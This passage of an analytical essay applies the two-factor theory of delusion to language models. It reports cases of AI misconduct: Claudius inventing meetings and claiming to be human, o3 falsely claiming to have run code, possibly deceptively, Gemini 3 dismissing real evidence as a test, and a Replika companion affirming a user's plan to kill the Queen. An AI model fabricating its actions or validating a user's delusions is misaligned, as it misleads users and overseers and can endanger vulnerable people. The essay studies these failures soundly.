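The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. The model refused to accept that it was 2025 and suggested that he was tricking it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them fakes. It claimed to find "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and argued that the thumbnails in a page of Google image results were AI-generated.

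Karpathy then noticed that he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and admitted it was wrong. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes the model's reply, "My internal clock was wrong", along with an apology and the explanation that its training data ended in 2024. That explanation is plausible, though a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with outdated instructions.

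This date case looks the most like Fred's. The false idea came from inside the system, other people's evidence did not shift it, and the model made up specific reasons to reject that evidence. But it may have been reasonable to distrust what Karpathy showed the model, because a user can forge an article more easily than the results of a web search. If the model gave the search results more weight for that reason, its sudden reversal was a normal response to better evidence.

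Gemini 3 was less reasonable in treating 2025 as so improbable to begin with. Developers finish collecting training data before they release a model, so the data are always out of date by the time anyone uses it. A model whose data end in 2024 should therefore treat 2025 or later as the likely year. Gemini 3 could explain this after the search but did not apply it before. Similarly, Young's Capgras patients found the idea of an impostor absurd in Young's case but not in their own. A researcher could test the parallel by asking Gemini 3 in what year another chatbot, with data ending in 2024, is probably being used.

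The problem continued after the release, so outdated instructions can't be the whole explanation. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit some of her work. The instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in its chain of thought the model treated that date as fictional and the existence of GPT-5 as doubtful. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this. Another user reported that Gemini often treated the date as doubtful while helping with code, and sometimes did the same with its own search results.

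*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives further examples from February 2026. When the writer asked who leads the US Department of War, the model found recent news reports and reasoned that they looked like "alternate reality or satire", but it still correctly named Pete Hegseth. On another question, it concluded that the search results were simulated and that someone was testing it. The writer found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

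Blair suspects that Google trained the model so heavily on tests that it became too quick to assume it was being tested. Even during a casual coding task, it estimated the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10 and 65 per cent. This tendency would help explain why evidence had so little effect. A news report from 2026 is surprising if the year is 2024, but not if the report is part of a test that simulates 2026. The test hypothesis can explain away almost any evidence, much as Nie says conspiracy theories do.

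In these later cases, the false idea appeared in the reasoning but seldom affected the answer. The Capgras delusion can also have little effect on behavior, as in patients who never look for the missing spouse. A simpler explanation is that the model treated the present as a hypothetical and answered within it. It could treat a false premise the same way, giving the user a false answer with no sign that it had not accepted the premise.

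*When Models Know Better*, an informal test, points to this explanation for some false justifications. It gave Gemini three false premises in academic language, including that a circle has four corners, and the model invented terms and equations to support all three. When then asked in the same session what was true, Gemini answered correctly every time, identified the institutions it had invented as nonexistent, and described its earlier replies as compliance with a counterfactual framework. Karpathy's model did not pass this kind of test, because it kept denying the date even when the date itself was under discussion.

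Sometimes the error reaches the answer. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes asking Gemini to convert a website to another format. The model offered to add references about a war but invented all the links, then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The version on Gemini's own website gave the user several good, current links. The user guessed that Google had trained the two versions differently, though different access to search could also explain the difference.

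### The shopkeeper that claimed to be a person

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* recounts that on 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, although there was no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.

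Overnight, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

The episode ended on 1 April with another fabrication. Claudius's notes described a meeting with security at which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius gave employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

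Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Role-play is a plausible explanation for what Claudius said. Its instructions called it a "digital agent", but they also gave it a name, a business to own and a home office. Almost every business owner in the training text is a person, who can visit suppliers and wear a blazer. The address Claudius gave came from a cartoon, which also suggests that the model was continuing a story.

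The way the episode ended suggests that consistency with earlier text also mattered. The employees' objection was correct, but accepting it alone would have left the previous day's claims unexplained. The story about the joke explained those claims and was compatible with the objection. An auxiliary hypothesis usually protects a false belief, but this one allowed Claudius to drop it.

Claudius's notes may have made its errors last longer. The full history of the shop was too long for the model's context, so it kept notes to consult later. An invented meeting in those notes would look the same as a real one when the model next read them, and believing one's own records is not a failure of belief evaluation. Anthropic does not report whether the conversation with Sarah also came from the notes.

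Claudius made many other mistakes during the month. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it was offering discount codes again within days of announcing that it would end them. Customers easily talked it into lower prices, so it was not generally resistant to other people's arguments. A weakened check would produce roughly this wide a range of errors, but a model that could not manage such a long task would make them too.

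### Claims to have run code

In the cases above, the model was wrong about the date or about what it was. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 made false claims about what it had just done. The model often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. When asked for a large prime number, for instance, it gave a number and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error and claimed that it could no longer recover the original number. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

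The model invented a cause for each objection, as Bing's chatbot did with the phone, but nobody had given it a false premise and its training data were not out of date on the point. One explanation Transluce suggested is that the model had only its finished answer to go on when the user asked where the number came from, because OpenAI's system removed the chain of thought from the context after each reply. People who publish a large prime have usually run a program to find it, so the model may have inferred that it had done so too. If so, it confabulated to fill in a missing record, as Lindsey's models did when they gave reasons for a word he had planted.

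The model may instead have been deceiving the user. Halstead and Westover found that when they asked o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, to do certain tasks beyond its abilities, its chain of thought frequently showed an intention to deceive. If the same was true of o3, then o3 had correctly judged the claim to be false, and the two-factor theory would not apply.

Deception of this kind seems to depend on the task. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents work together. After running 16 models there for dozens to hundreds of hours each, AI Digest had found no case in which a model expressed in its chain of thought an intention to lie and then lied. It did find many falsehoods that served the agents' own interests. Halstead and Westover studied requests they knew often led to deception, which may explain the difference. Neither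 finding establishes what o3 was doing, because a chain of thought is an incomplete record.

### Delusions shared between a user and a chatbot

Sometimes the false premise is the user's own delusion. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot service Replika. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a type of villain from *Star Wars*. Sarai affirmed this, told him he was well trained and agreed that the plan could work.

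The philosopher Lucy Osler discusses the case in *Hallucinating with AI*. She argues that people usually think of chatbots as hallucinating "at" users, by giving them false information, and overlook how users can come to hallucinate "with" them. She draws on theories of distributed cognition, according to which thinking can extend beyond the brain. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. On some of these theories, the notebook is part of how Otto remembers.

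A chatbot can work like Otto's notebook if someone relies on it to remember or plan, and its errors then enter the person's own thinking. But a chatbot replies, unlike a notebook, and Osler thinks it is unusual because users also experience it as something like another person, whose agreement makes a belief seem more real. She argues that the chatbot helped to sustain and elaborate Chail's delusion, which was therefore distributed across the two of them.

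That is a stronger claim than saying that a chatbot encouraged a man who was already deluded. Osler treats distribution as a matter of degree that depends, for example, on how much the user trusts the tool and how personalised it is. This makes it hard to say what evidence would distinguish a distributed delusion from an ordinary one with outside encouragement. The weaker claim is enough for the two-factor theory, because it gives the chatbot a role in maintaining the belief.

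A chatbot that agrees with a patient would have the opposite effect to relatives who argue, and it is always available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives an idea a probability of 1 per cent and assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. If the user treats five agreements as independent, the odds rise by a factor of 3^5, or 243, from 1:99 to about 2.5:1, which is a probability of 71 per cent. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence that the idea is true. The user has reasoned correctly from a mistaken view of the chatbot, which is an ordinary error rather than an abnormality.

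Psychiatrists traditionally call a delusion that one person passes to another *folie à deux*. The two are typically close and have little contact with anyone else, and separating them is supposed to help the second person give up the belief. The second person needs no abnormal signal of their own, because the idea comes from the first person. A chatbot that goes along with a user's delusion is in a similar position to the second person. Starting a new conversation acts as a separation, unless the service carries over information from earlier chats.

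The comparison is weaker when applied to the user. Someone who wins over a sceptical relative has at least had to answer the relative's objections. A chatbot may agree straight away, giving the user similar support without having to be persuaded.

### How models respond as delusional talk escalates

A single conversation such as Chail's can't show how other models would have responded to him. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same script of 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The imaginary user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. His messages begin with mildly odd experiences and move towards psychotic ideas, some about the AI itself.

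Four trained psychology students rated every reply on a four-point scale. The scale ran from naive engagement with what the user said to a stable clinical framing, which treats what the user said as a sign of a mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when a model advised the user to talk to chatbots less or to stop. The table gives the day nine of the models reached each point.

| Model | First clinical framing | Stable clinical framing | First advice to step away | Days with that advice |
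|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | Never | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 24 | Never | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 22 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 26 | Never | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | Never | 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never | 0 |

Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4, also never got beyond naive engagement. Sterna and colleagues say all four helped construct the delusion. By contrast, they think Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill too soon, since his experiences were still mild on day 3. Wagner's models similarly challenged sound premises when he told them to check premises.

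Some models recognised the problem without advising the user to step away, so this advice is a poor guide to whether a model has recognised a delusion. Both GPT-5.1 models eventually settled on a clinical framing but never gave this advice. They tended instead to present themselves as the user's helper, though the raters agreed poorly about emotional support. The three Claude 4.5 models accounted for 75 of the 93 days on which any model advised stepping away.

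Over the month, the four models that stayed naive began to discuss the content of the user's ideas less and offer more emotional support. Their replies therefore tracked his decline, although the models never described it in clinical terms. This looks more like accommodating the user than adopting his delusion, but the study can't settle which it was because nobody asked the models separately whether his claims were true.

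Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have gone differently. The script was fixed, and the imaginary user's delusion grew whatever the model replied. The study therefore shows how models respond to a growing delusion, but not whether their responses make it grow.

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) simulated users who responded to the chatbot's replies. They took the Reddit histories of 1,166 people who often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and of 18,596 similar people who did not post about mental health. A language model imitated these people, using five posts from each as examples. The simulated users held 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two much smaller models, a Llama and a Qwen.

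A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. The scores of simulated users from the first group rose as the conversations went on, while those of the control group stayed level or fell. The reported average increase was 233 per cent over the control group. Language questioning reality and language showing compulsive reasoning increased the most.

The classifier learned from posts that the researchers had labelled mainly according to the forum they came from. When two people labelled 100 posts by hand, they agreed with those labels 80 per cent of the time. Some of the forums were about depersonalisation (feeling detached from oneself) or excessive daydreaming, neither of which requires a delusion. The score therefore measures how closely a text resembles posts in these forums, not how firmly its writer holds a belief.

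The simulated users were also language models, and a model that starts by imitating a paranoid post may become more paranoid as it continues the text, whatever the chatbot replies. But the scores rose much less when Shimgekar and colleagues adjusted the chatbots' replies to the user's current score. The replies therefore affected the scores, at least when the user was another language model.

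## What changes when there is no perceptual channel

Nobody has settled whether language models have experiences of any kind. Assuming they have none, it is worth testing the objection that they are incapable of anything like a delusion because they have no experience to misread.

### The argument from lack of experience

On that assumption, the objection defeats Maher's theory as he usually stated it, because a system without experiences has no crackling wall to explain. Endorsement accounts also fail, because the model has no experience to take at face value. A model that accepts a user's claim about glass is accepting another person's word, although it might look as though it were endorsing an experience.

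The objection doesn't defeat the version of the theory based on abnormal data. These data may be unconscious, as Fred's are. For Coltheart and colleagues, an observation is any proposition that a reasoner takes for granted while testing hypotheses. A false premise meets this definition if the model takes it for granted, and so does a false claim in the model's weights.

The comparison with language models does not cover every delusion. Coltheart and colleagues allow that delusions of reference and persecution, the most common in psychiatric illness, may start from conscious experiences. A model without experiences could at most resemble patients whose abnormal data are unconscious.

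A critic could restate the objection without mentioning experience. Fred may be unaware of the missing response, but what is missing is a response to a real woman in front of him, whereas a text-only model has never encountered glass. The best reply is that people have no direct access to the world either. Coltheart and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought perception uses the same processes as ordinary reasoning. An elliptical image on the retina could come from an upright ellipse or a tilted circle, and the visual system has to infer which.

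A person who is unsure about the shape of a plate can pick it up or walk round it to get data that don't depend on the first image. A model that can only read what a user types has no equivalent way to check. This difference could change what the theory predicts, whereas the model's lack of experience mostly does not.

People who lose a sense can still have delusions about it. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual cortex leaves patients blind, yet they insist that they can see. Coltheart and colleagues explain such cases as old beliefs that survive because the signal that should correct them never arrives. Anton's syndrome is a better comparison than Capgras delusion for the models that denied the date, since they had no clock to correct an outdated belief. The resemblance begins only when a model rejects the date after someone supplies it, because a model that hasn't been told the date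 merely lacks information.

Clinicians also consider a patient's experience when identifying a delusion. They look for an implausible belief that resists argument, and for what Coltheart and colleagues call "a sense of absolute knowing". A model can state that it is 99 per cent confident, but this doesn't establish that it feels sure. But the theory predicts that the false claim will survive contrary evidence, and researchers can test that without knowing what the model feels, if anything. On this point, the objection affects only whether "delusion" is the right word.

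### How long the false signal lasts

According to the two-factor theory, Fred has only one delusion partly because his abnormal signal, unlike most odd ideas, returns every time he sees his wife. A false premise in a prompt appears once and is gone when the conversation ends.

Within the conversation, the premise is at least as persistent as Fred's signal, because it stays in the context for every token of the answer. But the model processes the same statement each time, while Fred has a new encounter, even if the same stroke explains all of his encounters.

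If a model's check were weakened as the theory proposes for patients, the model should usually reject a premise that a user mentioned once in passing and go along with one that the user kept repeating. In the experiments by Sathyanathan and colleagues, a single request was often enough. Either the check in those models was much weaker than a patient's, or it did not run, or the models were merely complying. None of these possibilities fits theorists' explanation of isolated delusions.

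In a direct test, the user would state a false premise once, move on to other subjects, and later ask a question that depends on the premise. In a second set of conversations, the user would restate the premise before each new subject. In a third set, the user would repeat an irrelevant sentence just as often, to control for length. A clear effect of repeating the premise would strengthen the comparison between models and patients, although a tendency to placate insistent users could also produce it.

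The objection about persistence applies only to premises in prompts. A false association in the weights can affect the model in any conversation where a relevant question comes up, and the user can't remove it. Many systems also keep notes or memories between sessions, and a false statement in them returns whenever the model reads it. The shop assistant Claudius depended on such notes.

### Everything arrives as text

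Coltheart and colleagues, describing the evidence against Fred's belief, distinguish internal data from his damaged nervous system from information he gets through his senses and other people. The damage doesn't change the engraving on his wife's ring, so patients without a delusion can use one source to correct the other.

A text-only model receives the user's premise, the evidence against it and its own earlier words as tokens in one context. Chat systems mark where each speaker's turn begins, but the marks are tokens too, and a news article that the user pastes into a message becomes part of the user's turn. If the user has altered the article, the model can't look outside the conversation to find out.

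*Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical paper on why models produce falsehoods, argues that none of a model's inputs is a reliable source of truth, because the training text contains errors, users can be wrong or deceptive, search results can be wrong, and companies add hidden instructions. These points are correct, but the same argument would apply to people, whose senses and friends sometimes mislead them. Checking a claim against unreliable sources can still work if they don't all make the same errors. If two sources are each wrong on 10 per cent of claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 per cent. If the second merely copies the first, both will be wrong on 10 per cent, so consulting the second doesn't help.

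Without senses, a text-only model has fewer checks, but by this standard it still has one fairly independent source, its stored knowledge. It acquired this knowledge before the conversation began, and the user can't change it. To use the knowledge as a check, the model has to find the relevant part. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that any computer could do this, because almost any belief might be relevant to almost any question and searching them all would take too long. Coltheart and colleagues thought him too pessimistic. Language models now often retrieve relevant facts on almost any subject, but they also miss many they have encoded.

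### Whether models can tell their own words from the user's

When a model justifies a false premise, its justification becomes part of the context. If the model later treats that justification as something the user supplied, the premise will appear to have outside support. Avoiding this error requires reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish self-generated information from information that came from outside.

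Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test that psychologists use with people. They gave pairs of related words to six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In half of the pairs the model had to copy the second word, and in the other half the second word was blank and the model had to generate one. They then asked the model whether each second word had come from outside or from the model itself.

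All six models identified their own words 100 per cent of the time when the question came immediately, but a model that answered "mine" every time would get the same score. One of the smallest models attributed only 47.9 per cent of the supplied words correctly when the questions came in separate turns. Some errors began when a model replaced a supplied word with one of its own while copying, which made its claim to have produced the word partly true.

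In a harder version, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the questions began. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say where the second had come from. Ranjan and colleagues ran 4,800 of these conversations and collected 72,000 judgements. In half the conversations, the models received feedback on every answer.

| Delayed test | Supplied words attributed correctly | Own words attributed correctly | Average of the two |
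|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Guessing would give an average of 50 per cent. Without feedback, the models tended to answer that a word had come from outside, whether or not it had. Feedback removed this tendency but did not make the models more accurate overall. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations.

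The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On a measure of discrimination where 0 means none, most models scored close to 0 without feedback, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 in the shorter conversations. An unbiased judge with that score would be right about 84 per cent of the time. Feedback raised Llama 3.3's score to 2.28 but lowered the smallest Gemma model's to −0.95, meaning it systematically gave the wrong answer. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the largest model, Llama 4, did no better than much smaller ones on several measures.

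The models could in principle have looked back at the conversation to see which words had been blank, which suggests that they failed to use information they had. However, they ran with the default settings of a program called Ollama, and according to Ollama's *Context length*, the default context holds between 4,000 and 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's memory. At the lower end, the beginning of the longest conversations might no longer have been available.

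People make similar errors in comparable word tasks, where they often report seeing a word they had only imagined. Researchers have linked more serious failures of reality monitoring to hallucinations and delusions in schizophrenia. A model that confuses its own words with a user's is therefore not clearly abnormal by human standards.

A model that confuses the sources of its evidence could maintain a false claim even if it weighs that evidence correctly. In the earlier worked example, three assertions raised the probability of an unlikely claim to about 72 per cent when the reasoner treated them as independent. A model would reach the same figure if the user asserted the claim once and the model restated it twice, then mistook its own restatements for independent outside reports.

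The theory would have to rule out this alternative to the second factor. Nobody has shown that it explains real cases. Ranjan and colleagues tested single words rather than claims, and none of their six models is among today's leading ones. But some of the models Madiraju tested made a mistake of this general kind when they attributed a premise to a passage that did not contain it.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. A researcher would let a model justify a false premise, ask it which of the supporting facts the user had supplied, then label every statement with its true source and challenge the premise again. If the model now gave up the premise, it had probably been treating its own words as evidence. If it had attributed everything correctly and still defended the premise, a failed check would become a more likely explanation.

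### What images, search and tools add

Many current models can examine images, search the web and run programs. These abilities do not fully remove the objection about perception, because an additional input is not always an independent check. A user could support the story about glass with a genuine photograph of an old window that is thicker at the bottom. The photograph would make the false explanation more convincing, even though it shows only the thickness of the glass and not its cause.

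Search has a similar weakness. A model that searches for why glass flows will tend to find pages that discuss or repeat the myth, and several pages that copy one another are no better evidence than one.

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested how well models explain systems that give them real feedback. In one task, models tried to improve a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. In the other, they adjusted a machine-learning system's training settings. Measurements showed whether each change had worked. An explanation counted as "grounded" if the cause it named matched the measured changes.

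In the compiler task, the models could observe little of what determined performance, and their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were grounded. In the other task, where the causes were easier to observe, explanations were grounded 30 points more often than changes succeeded. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. The 61-point difference between the tasks is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 33.1 to 91.3), and two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. Even so, feedback from the world can evidently improve what a model does while leaving its explanation false.

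Chacón Sartori offers a measure of how much a set of observations reveals about the causes behind them:

Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the causes before any observation, and I(O; C) is how much the observations reduce it. The gap is 0 when the observations remove all the uncertainty and 1 when they remove none. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A search tool that returns supporting pages whether or not the claim is true does not reduce the uncertainty, so the gap is 1. A tool that gives the right verdict 90 per cent of the time, for true and false claims alike, reduces it by about 0.53 bits, leaving a gap of about 0.47.

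The model also has to trust reliable sources, which Gemini 3 did not always do when its own searches contradicted its idea of the date. Similarly, a patient with Capgras delusion has working eyes and honest friends. Access to independent evidence doesn't help a reasoner who explains it away. Tools therefore make the comparison with patients fairer, because a lack of evidence no longer explains the errors of a model with a working search tool.

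Several results together would show that a tool provides an independent check. First, the tool's output must depend on the world and not on the premise, and the model's conclusion should follow that output. An experimenter could test this by telling a model in a simulated laboratory that a tank is at 80°C, then varying the thermometer reading. Second, the model should give a reading more weight when it comes from the tool than when the user reports it, but should give the tool less weight once the thermometer has proved faulty. The same reading could be presented as a tool result in some trials and as the user's remark in others. Finally, the model should correct the reasons it gives as well as its answer. Ranjan and colleagues did not test whether models can keep track of tool outputs and retrieved documents.

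### Normality without a healthy baseline

If a factor has to be an abnormality, it is hard to say what would count as one in a language model, because the model has no healthy state for comparison. Comparing its answers to loaded questions with its answers to direct ones can reveal a lapse, but that lapse may be a normal result of its training.

*Language Without Propositions* argues that training rewards plausible and fluent text, not truth. It cites work showing that some false claims, such as the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, are far more common in published text than their corrections. A model that repeats the myth has learned its training text well. The psychiatric definition of delusion excludes beliefs that a person's culture shares. If training text is the nearest thing a model has to a culture, the most common errors in that text would not count as delusions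 when the model repeats them.

Later training may also reward a model for accepting what users say. Coltheart and colleagues defend the exemption for religious faith by suggesting that natural selection may have shaped human belief mechanisms to produce supernatural beliefs, in which case those mechanisms are working properly when they do. By the same reasoning, if training selected a model for accepting premises, the model is not malfunctioning when it accepts a false one.

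Two-factor theorists have a good reply, since their method doesn't depend on a standard of health. They infer the second factor by comparing people who share the first factor, and they don't require either factor to involve brain damage. A researcher can make the same kind of comparison between two models that know the same facts and receive the same premise. If one rejects the premise and the other defends it, something about the model that defends it needs explaining.

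The nearest equivalent to a patient's earlier health is the same model at an earlier stage of training. Researchers could test a model before and after a stage that rewards agreement with users. If it answered direct questions as well as before but rejected fewer false premises, the training would have weakened a check the model once had. There would be no reason to think a check had failed if the model had never rejected false premises. *Language Without Propositions* mentions evidence that heavy training towards one goal can increase false output in neighbouring areas, so such a loss is at least plausible.

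Whoever sets the baseline can also be wrong. Coltheart and colleagues give the example of Martha Mitchell, the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general. People at first dismissed her concerns about corruption in the White House as delusional, but the concerns were justified. Similarly, a model that contradicts an answer key may have the better evidence, especially if the key is out of date.

Most of this concerns how to count factors. If models normally accept premises, then a model that defends a false one isn't abnormal, and the dispute over whether delusion takes one factor or two becomes meaningless for models. The predictions are still meaningful, because researchers can test whether a model's checking of premises can weaken while its knowledge stays intact, and whether that weakness spreads to other topics.

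### Whether a model has beliefs

A delusion is usually a belief, and many philosophers and scientists doubt that language models have beliefs. *Language Without Propositions* develops a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that nothing inside a model corresponds to a proposition, such as "Paris is the capital of France". It argues that models represent tokens and the relations between them, whereas only whole propositions can be true or false. If so, a model cannot distinguish truth from falsity.

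This objection could undermine the theory's predictions as well as its vocabulary. If nothing in a model represents a claim as true or false, no process can evaluate whether claims are true, and there would be nothing for a second factor to damage.

The philosopher David Chalmers takes the opposing view. He looks for propositional content in a model's middle layers, drawing on theories of how to work out a stranger's beliefs and meanings from scratch. *Language Without Propositions* replies that he plays down how often models produce falsehoods, and that further training can make such content unstable. But frequent falsehoods are weak evidence that a model can't represent truth. They would also occur if the model represented the truth but that representation had too little influence on its output, which is what a failed check would amount to.

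Experiments on activations favour Chalmers to some extent. The implanted falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues' probes could still pick out also fared worse in debate, so something in the model varies with truth and seems related to what the model will defend. This signal could be tracking something simpler than truth, such as how well a claim fits the rest of the training text. To rule that out, researchers would need to test true claims that fit badly and false ones that fit well.

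Chacón Sartori follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in applying words like "understanding" to a system when they help to predict and explain its behaviour, which avoids the question of what a model really believes. By this test, models have beliefs in some cases and not in others. Slocum and colleagues trained models to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, and the models used related assumptions in estimates that never mentioned the claim. Saying that they believed it helps to predict what they will do, so they could have something like a delusion. A model that explains why glass flows and then denies that it flows, depending on the wording, is hard to predict in this way and is only inconsistent.

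The October 2026 work on Moore's paradox is relevant to belief but does not settle the question. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense when a woman called Robin said them. The models mostly rated them as more sensible than an outright contradiction but less sensible than an ordinary sentence, as people do.

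The researchers then changed the situation so that Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added a comment. People can read words aloud without believing them. With reasoning on, the share of "makes sense" answers rose by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence in the same classroom. The models could therefore distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it. A model that justifies a false premise may be asserting it or reciting it, and only sincere assertion would resemble a delusion.

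However, the models do not seem to have reached these judgements by working out what Robin believed. Zheng and colleagues asked them separately what Robin would say in each of 12 situations, and which situations could have led her to say what she did. The answers often conflicted. With reasoning on, when the models had predicted that Robin would not say her odd sentence in a situation, they still accepted that situation as a possible source of the sentence in 27 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the model family. Some models named Moore in their reasoning in more than 89 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

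That is evidence about how models judge other people's words. It doesn't show that models have beliefs. Nor does it show that they lack them, since a person with beliefs could also apply a memorised rule about Robin. A more relevant experiment would test for the paradox in a model's own behaviour. Researchers would ask a model to justify a premise, then ask it in a setting that called for sincerity whether it accepted the premise, and compare both answers with what it did in a task that depended on whether the premise was true.

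Philosophers disagree in much the same way about whether patients believe their delusions. People who claim to be Napoleon seldom try to contact their troops. Some patients with Cotard delusion say that they do not exist, which seems impossible to believe, because one has to exist to believe anything. Coltheart and colleagues still treat delusions as beliefs. They reply that action depends on motives as well as beliefs, that illness disturbs motives, and that patients may hide a belief to stay out of hospital. Training may similarly teach models not to act on or repeat certain claims. A mismatch between a model's words and actions therefore doesn't prove that it has no belief, but this explanation could excuse almost any mismatch unless there is independent evidence of the belief.

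The philosopher Gregory Currie and his colleagues suggest that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. On their account, a patient who claims to be Napoleon only imagines that he is. The two-factor theory could survive this change. Its first factor would explain what the patient imagines, and its second would explain why he fails to recognise it as imagination. Currie's account may fit models better, because it requires only that a system lose track of the status of its own output. The delayed word test shows that models can lose track of where their words came from.

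Researchers could test this by asking a model to build on a false premise for many turns as open fiction. They would then tell it the fiction was over and ask what was true. Gemini passed a short, informal version of this test by identifying the institutions it had invented. If, after a longer story, a model cited its own inventions as facts it had been given, it would have made the mistake that Currie attributes to patients, even if it had never believed the premise.
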